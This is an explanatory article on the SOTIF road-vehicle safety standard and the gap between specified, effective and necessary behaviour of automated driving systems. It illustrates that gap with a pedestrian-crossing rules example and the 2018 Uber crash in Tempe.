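# Expected, intended and necessary behaviour of a system in SOTIF, the road-vehicle standard on safety of the intended functionality

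## What it means for behaviour to be intended, effective or necessary

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of road-vehicle engineering that deals with the harm a driving system can do even when every part of it works. Its main standard is ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). SOTIF depends on distinguishing what developers specified, what the system does on the road, and what it would have to do there to serve its purpose. Any two of these can agree while the third differs.

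### A pedestrian beside the crossing

An automated car approaches a junction in a German town. The road ahead has a pedestrian crossing marked with painted lines and a blue sign. A pedestrian standing on the pavement between the car and the crossing is about to cross the road outside the marked area.

Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024) worked this case through on paper in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*. Under the German traffic code, drivers must give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a crossing. The code gives no method for recognising that intention, so the team had to assume that a pedestrian close to the crossing intends to cross. In the rules they wrote from this, painted lines and a blue sign ahead of the car make a valid crossing, and pedestrians in the zone next to a valid crossing are taken to intend to cross.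 The car stays in its lane in either case, stopping if there is an intention to cross and otherwise keeping its desired speed.

The team then ran a reasoner, a program that draws the logical consequences of a set of rules. When the pedestrian was standing right at the crossing, the rules required the car to stop. When the pedestrian was nearer the car, outside the zone next to the crossing, the rules did not imply that the pedestrian intended to cross, so the car was to carry on at its desired speed. That scenario ended in contact with the pedestrian.

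The exercise used no real car, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a manufacturer correctly builds a car to these rules, and the car drives on, exactly as specified, in a situation where it needed to stop.

In a variation of this example, the team has repaired its rules by dropping the condition on exactly where the pedestrian stands, so the specification requires a stop here too. If the camera cannot distinguish the pedestrian's dark coat from a dark hedge and the car drives on, the specification is right and the car's behaviour is wrong. In another variation, the old rules still apply, but the software mistakes a litter bin at the crossing for a second pedestrian and the car stops. Stopping is the right behaviour, but it goes against the specification and happens only by luck.

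| Variation | What the specification lays down | What the car does | What the situation requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old rules, everything works | Drive on | Drives on | Stop |
| Repaired rules, camera misses the pedestrian | Stop | Drives on | Stop |
| Old rules, litter bin taken for a pedestrian | Drive on | Stops | Stop |

The lucky case deserves some suspicion, because an observer who looked only at the outcome would put it down as a success.

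The required behaviour is also not always the cautious one. Salem and colleagues point out that the repaired rules make the car stop for every pedestrian who stands on the pavement close to a crossing, even someone who is only waiting for a friend. German court decisions lend the repair some support, since judges have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross off the markings, but a car that stops for everyone standing near a crossing would not be very useful. The team suggests taking the pedestrian's posture into account in the next round, which will introduce new assumptions.

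The names for the last two columns come from *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), by Poddey, Brade and two other engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch. Effective behaviour is what the built system actually does, whether or not it succeeds. Necessary behaviour is what the system would have to do to meet its purpose.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 came close to the case in the first row of the table. A self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing under the supervision of a human operator on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street outside a crosswalk (WUNC, *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, 2019). The radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated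 the crash, reported that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

This case involved a weakness in perception as well as a gap in the design. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it lost track of where she was heading. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely. The investigators linked the two problems in a passage that Streetsblog California (2019) quotes, writing that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk.

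### Function, specification, hazard, risk

Most of the vocabulary is older than automated cars. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's function as what it is meant to do, and its behaviour as what it does to carry out that function, described as a sequence of states. Some of those states are internal, but the ones that matter for road safety are visible from outside, such as braking, steering and keeping speed.

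The same paper already describes the source of the SOTIF problem. A service, meaning the behaviour that users perceive, can fail because it does not comply with the specification or, as with the well-built car with the old rules, because the specification "did not adequately describe the system function".

A specification is a set of requirements, which differ from needs in that needs can be vague or conflict. In an example from Salem and colleagues, passengers want the car to stop for a pedestrian only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians want it to slow down early and respect their right of way. Engineers turn needs into requirements by settling such conflicts and writing the result in terms that someone can check. To do this, they have to make assumptions about how people will behave. It may be reasonable to assume that an adult at the kerb will let the car pass first, but wrong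 to assume the same of a child who believes she has right of way.

In ISO's vocabulary, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Since no car is free of risk, engineers aim for the absence of *unreasonable* risk, which is risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context by the valid moral concepts of their society. The definition of safety therefore includes a social judgement that technical data alone cannot settle.

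### Why a perfect match with the specification can still be wrong

In verification, engineers check whether a system matches its specification. In validation, they check whether it serves its purpose.

The crossing exercise included both. The faulty rules passed the reasoner's consistency check, which is a form of verification. The team recognised the contact with the pedestrian as a fault in the specification only when they compared the result with what people expect of a car near a crossing.

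More verification would not have helped, because the error is in the specification. Every verification test needs a correct result to compare against, and the tester takes it from the specification. For the pedestrian who stands short of the crossing, the old rules give "stay in lane, keep speed" as the correct result. The well-built car does this, so it passes, and it would pass any number of further tests of the same kind.

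Verification does still catch some wrong specifications, because specifications come in layers and engineers can verify a detailed one against the more general one above it. But above the most general specification there is no further document, only the needs of passengers, pedestrians, lawmakers and others, which people have never written down in full. Poddey and colleagues make much the same distinction. They say that verification compares descriptions that people could, at least in principle, write out completely, and that nobody can do this for the purpose of a car on a public road. This is why Salem and colleagues leave the validation of their rules to experts, such as lawyers, who have to judge whether a manoeuvre complies with the traffic code.

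In the SOTIF context, ISO uses "validation" more narrowly to mean assurance, based on examination and tests, that the vehicle will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. One such criterion might be a maximum number of incidents per hour. Validation in this sense can also reveal a wrong specification, but only if the criteria are well chosen.

### Who drives, and where

A wrong specification matters less when a human can make up for it. ISO 21448 uses a scale of driving automation from the engineering society SAE International, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the driver does everything, and at level 1 the driver and the system share control of steering and speed. A level 2 system controls both, but the driver still watches the road and steps in when something goes wrong. From level 3 upwards the system also watches the road, and engineers call it an automated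 driving system (ADS). At level 3 a user must remain ready to take over. At level 4 the system drives on its own under limited conditions, and at level 5 it does so without those limits.

If a level 2 car uses the old crossing rules, an attentive driver sees the pedestrian and brakes, supplying the necessary behaviour that the specification lacks. In a level 4 car, nobody supplies that behaviour.

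The limited conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). They can include the type of road, the time of day, the weather, or the car's speed. The definition covers the conditions under which a system is "designed" to function, and ISO notes that "designed" here means "specified". The ODD is therefore another thing that developers specify, and they can get it wrong. Salem and colleagues distinguish it from the target operational domain, the conditions in which people will expect the system to operate, whatever its design.

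Even a careful ODD is unlikely to keep awkward cases out. The pedestrian near the crossing is well inside the ODD of any car specified to drive on town streets with crossings. The road, light and weather are all ordinary, but the rules don't cover someone standing where she is.

Poddey and colleagues call an environment like the public road an open context. It has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so no one can describe it completely, and it keeps changing after the car is on sale. A fenced factory robot is a far easier case because its engineers can control most of what enters its cell. Car developers have to choose the part of the world they believe is relevant and specify behaviour for that part.

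### Faults in one standard, insufficiencies in the other

Two ISO standards divide the work of keeping such a system safe. ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers functional safety. It addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a random hardware failure or an error in design or programming. Engineers who apply it look for departures from the intended functionality. They assume that the intended functionality itself is safe, as ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448.

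ISO 21448 covers systems that can cause harm even without such faults. The cause can be either an insufficient specification or a limit of the technology, such as a sensor whose range is too short.

When a car drives past a pedestrian instead of stopping, which standard applies depends on the cause. ISO 26262 applies if the camera missed the pedestrian's dark coat because a connector had failed. ISO 21448 applies if the camera was working but could not distinguish the coat from a hedge. It also applies if the car detected the pedestrian but drove on because its rules did not cover stopping there.

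The border between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 is not sharp. ISO concedes that one could read an insufficient specification as a systematic fault, meaning one in the design and therefore in every car of the series. In practice, the remedy separates the two standards. A second computer is a good defence against the breakdown of the first, but if both run the old crossing rules, the car will still drive past the pedestrian. Both standards cover some other causes, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. Attacks by hackers fall under a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 also excludes established functions such as airbags and stability control, for which engineers already have trusted test methods.

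ISO is revising both texts. The second edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* was a working draft in July 2026, and the new vocabulary part of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* was a working draft in March 2026.

### "Intended" and "expected"

In these standards, "intended" means specified, not wished for. When the car follows the old rules and drives past the pedestrian, that is the intended behaviour, even though nobody at the company wanted it. Poddey and colleagues use a different word, "aimed", for what people meant but did not write down.

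"Expected" is harder to define because both developers and drivers have expectations. Developers expect the system to behave as they have documented and imagined it. Drivers base their expectations on the manual, advertising, or how the car has behaved before. ISO notes that behaviour which poses no unreasonable risk may still differ from what the driver expects. At level 2, the driver may expect the car to brake for a pedestrian while the developers expect the driver to do so. Used alone, "expected behaviour" means what the developers expect.

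The standard does little to distinguish these words. Its French title, *Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, means "safety of the expected function", where the English title has "intended".

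## When safety standards took the intended function to be safe (2011 to 2018)

ISO 26262 appeared in November 2011 as the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard on the functional safety of electronic systems. It suited functions such as anti-lock braking and stability control, which respond to the motion of the car itself. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a paper by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues for a Munich conference in May 2012, says that physical models describe that motion well enough for engineers to write a complete specification and show that the design is safe. Once a specification is complete and correct, the main remaining danger is that the product will depart from it. Most of ISO 26262 sets out how to prevent such departures or limit the harm they cause.

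### From item definition to safety goal

Engineers who apply the standard start with an "item", a system or group of systems that carries out a function of the whole vehicle. An automatic emergency brake is one example. They need a definition of what the item does and how it interacts with its surroundings.

The next step is a hazard analysis and risk assessment. The team combines a hazard, such as the brake activating for no reason, with a driving situation, such as a motorway with another car close behind. They rate this event for severity (S0 to S3, from no injuries to probably fatal ones), exposure (E0 to E4, how common the situation is) and controllability (C0 to C3, how hard it is for a driver to prevent harm). Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. The highest level, D, requires S3, E4 and C3, and each step down on any one scale generally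 lowers the level by one. If the team rates this event S3 and E4 but only C2, because most drivers behind could still brake in time, the result is ASIL C.

For each hazardous event, the team writes a safety goal. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example "unintended activation of the emergency brake must be prevented". The team then works out what behaviour will achieve the goal, how the system will produce that behaviour, and what this requires of the hardware and software. At each step, the team verifies the more detailed description against the one above it. A higher ASIL requires more demanding measures. The process ends with a safety validation of the vehicle.

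This process does not produce the item definition. Poddey and colleagues point out that engineers working to ISO 26262 need an adequate understanding of the function and its environment but must get it from elsewhere.

The hazard analysis does give a team a chance to notice a badly chosen function. For the car at the German crossing, the team could list failure to stop for a pedestrian as a hazard and write a safety goal against it. But if they define that goal using the old crossing rules, it will cover only pedestrians in the zone next to the crossing, and the car will still drive past the woman standing a few steps away.

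### What "design intent" covers

ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent", so whether that car is malfunctioning depends on what "design intent" means. The car is working properly if the design intent is the specification, but it is malfunctioning if the design intent is what the designers were trying to achieve, since they presumably wanted the car to avoid hitting people.

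Poddey and colleagues take the wider view of design intent, relating it to behaviour that causes no unacceptable harm. They read "unintended" as a departure from what the developers expected. On this reading, the definition covers behaviour that is both unexpected and unacceptably harmful, including cases that neither tests based on the developers' own models nor monitoring would reveal. They conclude that ISO 26262 already poses the full problem. The requirements for safety validation partly support this conclusion. Validation must give assurance that the safety goals are sufficient as well as achieved, and comparing the product with the goals cannot show that they are sufficient. Spanfelner and colleagues infer from this that validation under ISO 26262 extends to harm from inadequate models.

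There is also a good case for the narrower view. Poddey and colleagues explain that "intended" means specified in these standards, and it would be odd for "intent" to mean something broader within the same definition. The definition of failure has also moved towards breakdowns. In the wording Poddey and colleagues quote, an element fails when it can no longer perform a function "as required". In the 2018 edition, it fails when a fault ends an intended behaviour. ISO later took the narrower view when it justified having a separate SOTIF standard.

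The choice of reading makes little difference to a working engineer. Even on their wide reading, Poddey and colleagues find that ISO 26262 gives good support only for what follows from an adequate item definition and can be verified. The standard requires the engineer to decide whether the definition is adequate but gives no method for doing so. A safety validation might expose the problem with the old crossing rules, but only if someone thought to test with a pedestrian just outside the zone.

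### A specification needs true assumptions

Computer scientists had described this problem well before 2011. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a fault causes an error, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. ISO 26262 has the same sequence of fault, error and failure. But Avižienis and colleagues also count an inadequate specification as a cause of failure, so a mistake in writing the specification can be, in their sense, a fault introduced during development.

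Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson had given the relation a logical form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A requirement, R, is about the world outside the machine. A specification, S, is about what the machine does at its boundary with that world. To get from one to the other, engineers need assumptions about how the world behaves, W. A specification is good enough if R follows logically from W and S together:

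W, S ⊢ R

An airbag makes a convenient small example. An airbag controller cannot observe a crash as such, but it can measure acceleration.

- R: the airbag opens when, and only when, there is a crash.
- W: acceleration exceeds a certain threshold when, and only when, there is a crash.
- S: the airbag opens when, and only when, acceleration exceeds that threshold.

If W and S are both true, R must be true. But if the car hits a pothole hard enough to push the acceleration over the threshold, the airbag opens as S specifies even though there has been no crash, so R is violated. The logic is still valid, but it no longer guarantees R because W was false. Testing the controller against S will never reveal that W is false.

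Spanfelner and colleagues cite a real case that Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in June 2009, in which a pothole set off an airbag and this led to an accident. They also point out that the goal itself of opening an airbag in a crash rests on the assumption that opening it protects people. In some crashes it would be better for the airbag to stay closed, but engineers accept the assumption because it holds in the average case.

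The old crossing rules have the same structure. Their W includes the assumption that people who intend to cross will be standing in the zone next to the crossing.

### Driver assistance multiplies the assumptions

A car that reacts to other traffic depends on many more assumptions of this kind than an airbag controller does. Spanfelner and colleagues showed this with an emergency brake that uses only radar. The brake is supposed to activate if a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable, but only then, since a needless stop may cause a crash with the traffic behind.

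Radar detects reflections, so the engineers have to decide which reflections count as a vehicle. Reflections from a drink can or a gully cover may resemble those from a car if the radar cannot measure height. The engineers also have to decide when a collision has become unavoidable. Physics alone would let the system be certain of this only a few hundred milliseconds in advance, too late to be of much benefit. To brake earlier, the system has to rely on assumptions about drivers' reaction times, the state of the tyres and what other vehicles will do. Some of these will sometimes be false, and then the car brakes unnecessarily or fails to brake when it should.

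None of this involves a broken part. *Approval strategies for advanced driving assistance systems* also distinguishes the component failures that ISO 26262 addresses from the added risk that a system will misinterpret the situation and react wrongly.

Spanfelner and colleagues call the models behind such decisions insufficient. Some are oversimplified and treat alike cases that engineers should distinguish, such as crashes and potholes. Others are underspecified and cover only examples. Nobody can describe every object that a camera might see, so developers may record thousands of hours of driving, label what the recordings show, and fit a general-purpose model to the labels. The software requirements then describe the general-purpose model, and only the examples connect it to the safety goal. The paper notes that testing every neuron in an untrained neural network shows that each one works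 as a neuron should. Such tests don't show whether the trained network will keep the car from braking for a drink can.

Better sensors can reduce these problems but, according to the paper, never remove them. An object detector tuned to miss fewer real obstacles will generally report more false ones.

Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover insufficient models. They argued that airbags and stability control also depend on simplified models, so excluding insufficient models from the standard would mean excluding those functions too, which would leave it largely useless. This is a good argument that older functions have the problem too, but a weaker one for treating old and new functions alike, because Spanfelner and colleagues also say that the range of ambiguous accelerations is small enough not to matter in practice for an airbag. The ambiguity is much larger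 for a system that has to recognise objects and predict their movements.

They proposed accepting some residual risk and measuring it. For a camera-based system, engineers would identify the factors that could mislead the camera, test combinations of them, and estimate, with a stated level of confidence, how often the car would violate its safety goal. They would compare that rate with an accepted maximum and keep monitoring violations after the car was on sale. ISO 26262 already required such figures for random hardware failures. When the standard's second edition came out in December 2018, ISO was preparing a separate document on insufficiencies, the forerunner of ISO 21448.

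In *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Carl Bergenhem and colleagues used the term "semantic gap" for a difference in meaning between a requirement and the more detailed requirements below it. One obvious way to make the emergency brake's goal about "unintended activation" testable is to require that the brake must not activate if no obstacle is detected. This leaves a semantic gap, because when the radar mistakes a drink can for a car, it has detected an obstacle. The car may then brake without violating the requirement, although nobody meant it to brake for a can.

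Poddey and colleagues later used "semantic gap" more narrowly, for what is lost when people put their meaning into words. They treat it as one kind of "deductive gap", which can occur at any step from one description of a system to a more concrete one.

### Tempe, second by second

In 2018, engineers were still arguing over whether ISO 26262 suited cars at level 3 and above. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) described the debate as controversial a month after an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. ISO 26262 did not formally cover that car, because the standard is for electronics in series-production vehicles and Uber's driving system was still in development. The United States also had no mandatory federal safety standard for such systems.

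Although the crash is therefore not a test of ISO 26262, it shows in unusual detail how a car can kill someone without a component failure. The National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), draws on the car's own data. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

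Uber's software first classified an object and then, for most classes, assigned it a goal. If it classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict its path, but ignored those positions if the classification changed. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary.

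Herzberg was about 350 feet ahead of the car when the radar first detected her. The car was travelling at 44 mph on a dry, lit road at night. The following table condenses the timeline that the NTSB compiled from the data.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
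| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software kept one classification of the pedestrian long enough to predict her movement, it predicted that she would travel along the road beside the car, but she was walking across the road. The software planned to steer around her on the right 1.5 seconds before impact, and 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

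Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

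The system sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

Besides the delay, the limit on how quickly braking could increase was an obstacle. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², the software's maximum. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so it could not have reached that maximum in time even if it had started braking at once.

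### The design, the operator and the company

The investigators' statement that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians needs some qualification. The NTSB also explains that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but might still predict that they would cross if it consistently recognised them as pedestrians and measured their speed. It never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this, too, to the absence of a crosswalk, which is hard to reconcile with its account that the software could in principle recognise pedestrians elsewhere. The safest reading is that unstable perception and an incomplete design made each other worse. Each time the classification changed, the software lost the earlier positions that could have shown her crossing the road.

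In Zave and Jackson's terms, Uber's design depended on at least two assumptions about the world. The first was that people would rarely cross away from a crosswalk without the software recognising them as pedestrians. The second was that an attentive operator would deal with any emergency the software could not handle. Uber had reason to doubt that the software could manage with so little provision for jaywalkers. Its operators practised looking out for jaywalkers in training, using motorised dummies, and told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests.

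The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She last looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Police later drove the same car slowly towards an officer standing in for Herzberg, under the same lighting, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

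Uber had made this more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and it had no safety division. The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The list also included Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

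Uber had also given up the protection of Volvo's own emergency brake, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising conflicting commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the emergency brake would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these figures are probably optimistic.

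After the crash, Uber rewrote much of the design. The new software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay, even when braking could only make the impact less severe. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. In the company's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. Uber ran the simulation and had changed several things at once, so the result cannot show how much the missing provision for jaywalkers contributed to the crash. It suggests that a different design could have prevented the crash even with the operator looking at her phone.

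## The three-way distinction and how the gap arises (2019)

Less than a year after the Tempe crash, four Bosch engineers, Poddey, Brade, Stellet and Branz, published *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, a general explanation of how a driving system can match its specification and still do harm. The paper develops the same idea as the 2012 paper by Spanfelner and colleagues, which Wolfgang Branz had also worked on. Developers get from a product idea to working software through a series of increasingly concrete descriptions, and at each step they assume things about the world that may be false.

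### Expected, effective, necessary

Poddey and colleagues distinguish what developers expect a system to do from its effective behaviour and from the "effectively necessary behavior", which would serve its purpose without unacceptable loss. They write that a system's validity is "only related to the deviation between the effective" and the necessary behaviour. Developers' expectations therefore don't determine whether a system is valid, but developers have to rely largely on them because nobody can look up the necessary behaviour and tests only sample the effective behaviour.

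Expected behaviour is broader than the intended behaviour of the SOTIF standards because it includes what developers have in their heads as well as what is written down. Suppose the engineers who built a delivery van have watched it slow down beside parked cars for months and now count on this, although no requirement covers it. If a software update removes this behaviour, the van still shows its intended behaviour but no longer does what its engineers expect. Expected behaviour may well contain contradictions, since it draws on the documents and on the minds of perhaps hundreds of people.

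Later papers vary in their terminology. *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem* (2019), a shorter account for a conference in Paris that June, uses "required", "specified" and "implemented" for the three kinds of behaviour. These terms are easier to remember, but "specified" leaves out the unwritten part. Jesenski, Stellet and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Methods for Validation of Automated Driving*, refer to a "3-circles model". Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni (2026), in *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design*, split the expected behaviour in two. They call what people have in mind the "assumed behaviour" and reserve "expected behaviour" for formal models, so their "expected" is close to SOTIF's "intended".

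Poddey and colleagues write all three as the letter T with different marks. A bar marks what developers expect, a dagger what is effectively there, and a tilde the perfectly valid solution, which would do everything necessary and cause no loss.

| Symbol | Name | What it stands for | What developers can know of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T̄ | T-bar | The expected | The documents, and some of what colleagues have in mind |
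| T† | T-dagger | The effective | Samples, from tests and operation |
| T̃ | T-tilde | The perfectly valid | Never the whole of it |

### Purpose, context and realization

The T covers more than behaviour. It combines a purpose (what the system is for), a context (its surroundings) and a realization (the technical system itself). Poddey and colleagues call this combination the validation triangle. The three depend on one another. For example, a shuttle's behaviour may be valid when it carries staff around a fenced factory site but dangerous if its owner moves the unchanged shuttle to a high street.

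Developers cannot describe any corner of the triangle completely, not even the purpose. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the intended purpose, which people state, from the aimed purpose, which they have in mind. A robotaxi company might state that its cars take passengers to the address they enter. A passenger also expects the car not to let her out on a tram track. Everyone at the company would agree that it shouldn't, but perhaps nobody thought to write it down. The company can add a rule about tram tracks, but it will still have left out other expectations that seemed too obvious to mention.

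The context is open and has endlessly many features. Developers who think of a lorry carrying road signs, with a stop sign facing the car behind, can provide for it, but they may not think of a shop window that reflects oncoming traffic, or a man carrying a door. Any list of these features also goes out of date. Even a complete list of the kinds of road user in 2010 would not have included rental e-scooters.

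The realization can be hard to describe, even for the engineers who built it, because of emergent behaviour, which comes from the interaction of parts and which no part shows alone. In Uber's software in Tempe, for example, one rule discarded earlier positions and another predicted paths from them. Each rule is easy to understand. Nobody at Uber had decided that the software should work this way, but when the classification kept changing, the two rules together left it unable to work out which way a person was walking.

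### Why the goal is a valid system

Poddey and colleagues aim for a valid system, one free from *unacceptable* loss, because a perfect solution makes a poor target if nobody can describe it. In their notation, the valid solutions are T̃ plus those whose losses people would accept. Besides injuries, validity covers considerations such as security and product liability. A car that stops for everyone standing near a crossing delays its passengers, which is a loss, but one they may accept up to a point.

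There is another reason not to chase perfection. A product idea is short, and a vast number of possible systems would fit it. Each further step rules some of them out and draws the boundary around the rest in more detail. A detailed boundary can follow the perfect one more closely, but it is also harder for developers to understand, so their expectations are more likely to be wrong. Poddey and colleagues express the difference between the effective and the expected as something that depends on complexity:

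T† − T̄ = Δ(complexity)

In the crossing example, the team could add a rule about posture, then one about children, then one about people with prams, each fixing one case. After forty such rules, it might be hard for anyone to predict what the car will do when six apply at once. Poddey and colleagues want developers to find the best balance between leaving too much open and specifying too much, but they give no way to calculate it.

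A description can go wrong by leaving out something relevant or by including something it shouldn't. The crossing rules leave out the pedestrian standing a few steps from the zone. If an emergency brake treats drink cans as vehicles, its description of a vehicle includes too much. Either kind of error can cause an acceptable or an unacceptable loss. Braking for a can on an empty road annoys the driver, but braking for one on a motorway with a lorry close behind could kill someone.

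### From product idea to code

Poddey and colleagues call each step from one description to a more concrete one a deduction. The word is a little misleading, because a valid deduction in logic never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, while a developer's deduction can if it relies on assumptions that aren't among the premises. Developers often don't notice that they are making any assumptions.

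The idea comes from the "deductive models" of Spanfelner and colleagues, which are the knowledge and assumptions that link two descriptions of a system. Let A be a description that turns certain inputs into certain outputs, and B a more detailed description of the same system. The deductive model is a mapping A → B that pairs the inputs, outputs and functions of A with counterparts in B. For the emergency brake, it might pair "obstacle" in A with a certain pattern of radar reflections in B. In verification, engineers check that A and B react alike given these pairs, but not whether the pairs make sense. If a can and a car produce the same radar pattern, B treats them alike, and the verification still succeeds.

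A complete chain for the car at the German crossing might look like this. The middle two descriptions follow the traffic code and the old rules, and the first and last are invented.

| Description | Assumption needed for the next step |
| --- | --- |
| The car carries people through town without hurting anyone. | Giving way as the traffic code requires is enough to protect pedestrians. |
| The car gives way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a crossing. | People with this intention stand in the zone next to the crossing. |
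| The car stops if a pedestrian is standing in the zone. | The position that the camera reports is the pedestrian's real position. |
| The code stops the car if the reported position is inside a stored outline of the zone. | The outline matches the markings on the road. |

The first description covers the woman who is about to cross a few steps away from the markings. The second arguably covers her too, since German courts have sometimes allowed pedestrians to cross outside them. The third does not, because she is outside the zone. The false assumption about where people stand created this difference between the second and third descriptions, which is a deductive gap. Even if the team makes no further mistakes, the car it produces may still drive at her.

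A deductive gap is systematic, so every car built to the third description has this one.

Even the first line of the table is deduced, and there may be a semantic gap between the purpose and its wording. Spanfelner and colleagues noticed a similar gap in the emergency brake's goal of preventing unintended activation. The real goal is to keep road users from harm, and plenty of unintended braking harms nobody. Whoever wrote the goal assumed it was reasonable to prevent all unintended braking anyway.

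The example of a small drone shows how the seemingly harmless assumption about the camera in the third line can fail. Di Placido and colleagues describe a drone that was supposed to fly along the walls of an apartment, staying at least 200 mm away from them. It repeatedly hit the wall, although they found no programming fault. The controller used the localisation system's estimate of the distance. At one point the estimate was 210 mm when the real distance was 190 mm, so the controller treated the requirement as met when the drone was already too close. At some point between the requirement and the code, the estimated distance had replaced the real distance.

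Di Placido and colleagues suggest including the likely error in the model and keeping a larger estimated distance when the error grows. With an error of 20 mm, the controller would have to keep an estimated distance of 220 mm to guarantee a real distance of 200 mm. This relies on a new assumption, that the error stays at or below 20 mm, but it is a much better one because the developers have written it down and can test it.

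Courts have also dealt with such gaps. In the German airbag case of 2009, the appeal court found that strong blows to the underside of the car had caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. According to the Federal Court's judgment, reprinted by the German accident insurers' association DGUV (2009), the appeal court reasoned that the misfire was not due to a manufacturing defect because the airbag system had behaved as constructed. It found no design defect either, because the state of the art offered no way to prevent the misfire. The plaintiff then appealed to the Federal Court. Courts, much like engineers, treat whether a product departs from its design and whether the design was good enough as separate questions.

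Several deductions usually lie between what people aim for and a finished specification. Poddey and colleagues define the specification gap as the total difference between what a specification leads to in practice and the valid solution people were aiming for. This includes what developers lose when they first reduce a world of endless detail to a finite text.

### Why a lost case stays lost

Programmers normally work from the requirement they receive, not from the original product idea, and a supplier may never see anything but the requirement. Poddey and colleagues call this encapsulation and consider it part of any reasonable way of developing a system. A company could hardly finish a car if every programmer had to reconsider its purpose.

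The drawback is that a case missing from one description will also be missing from everything developers derive from it. If the third line of the table is T̄ᵢ, the description at level *i*, it does not cover a pedestrian outside the zone, and the next description, T̄ᵢ₊₁, will not cover her either, however carefully it is written. A sharper camera would only show more precisely that she is outside. The team has to go back to T̄ᵢ₋₁, the duty to give way, derive a new description from it that includes her, and then work down to code again.

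An observant programmer could add a line of code that stops the car for the pedestrian outside the zone, but a careful reviewer should flag that line as an error. As Spanfelner and colleagues explain, verification is supposed to show that a step adds no behaviour beyond the description above it. Stopping for her is added behaviour. If the programmer then persuades the team to change the requirement, the team has still gone back to an earlier step and redesigned.

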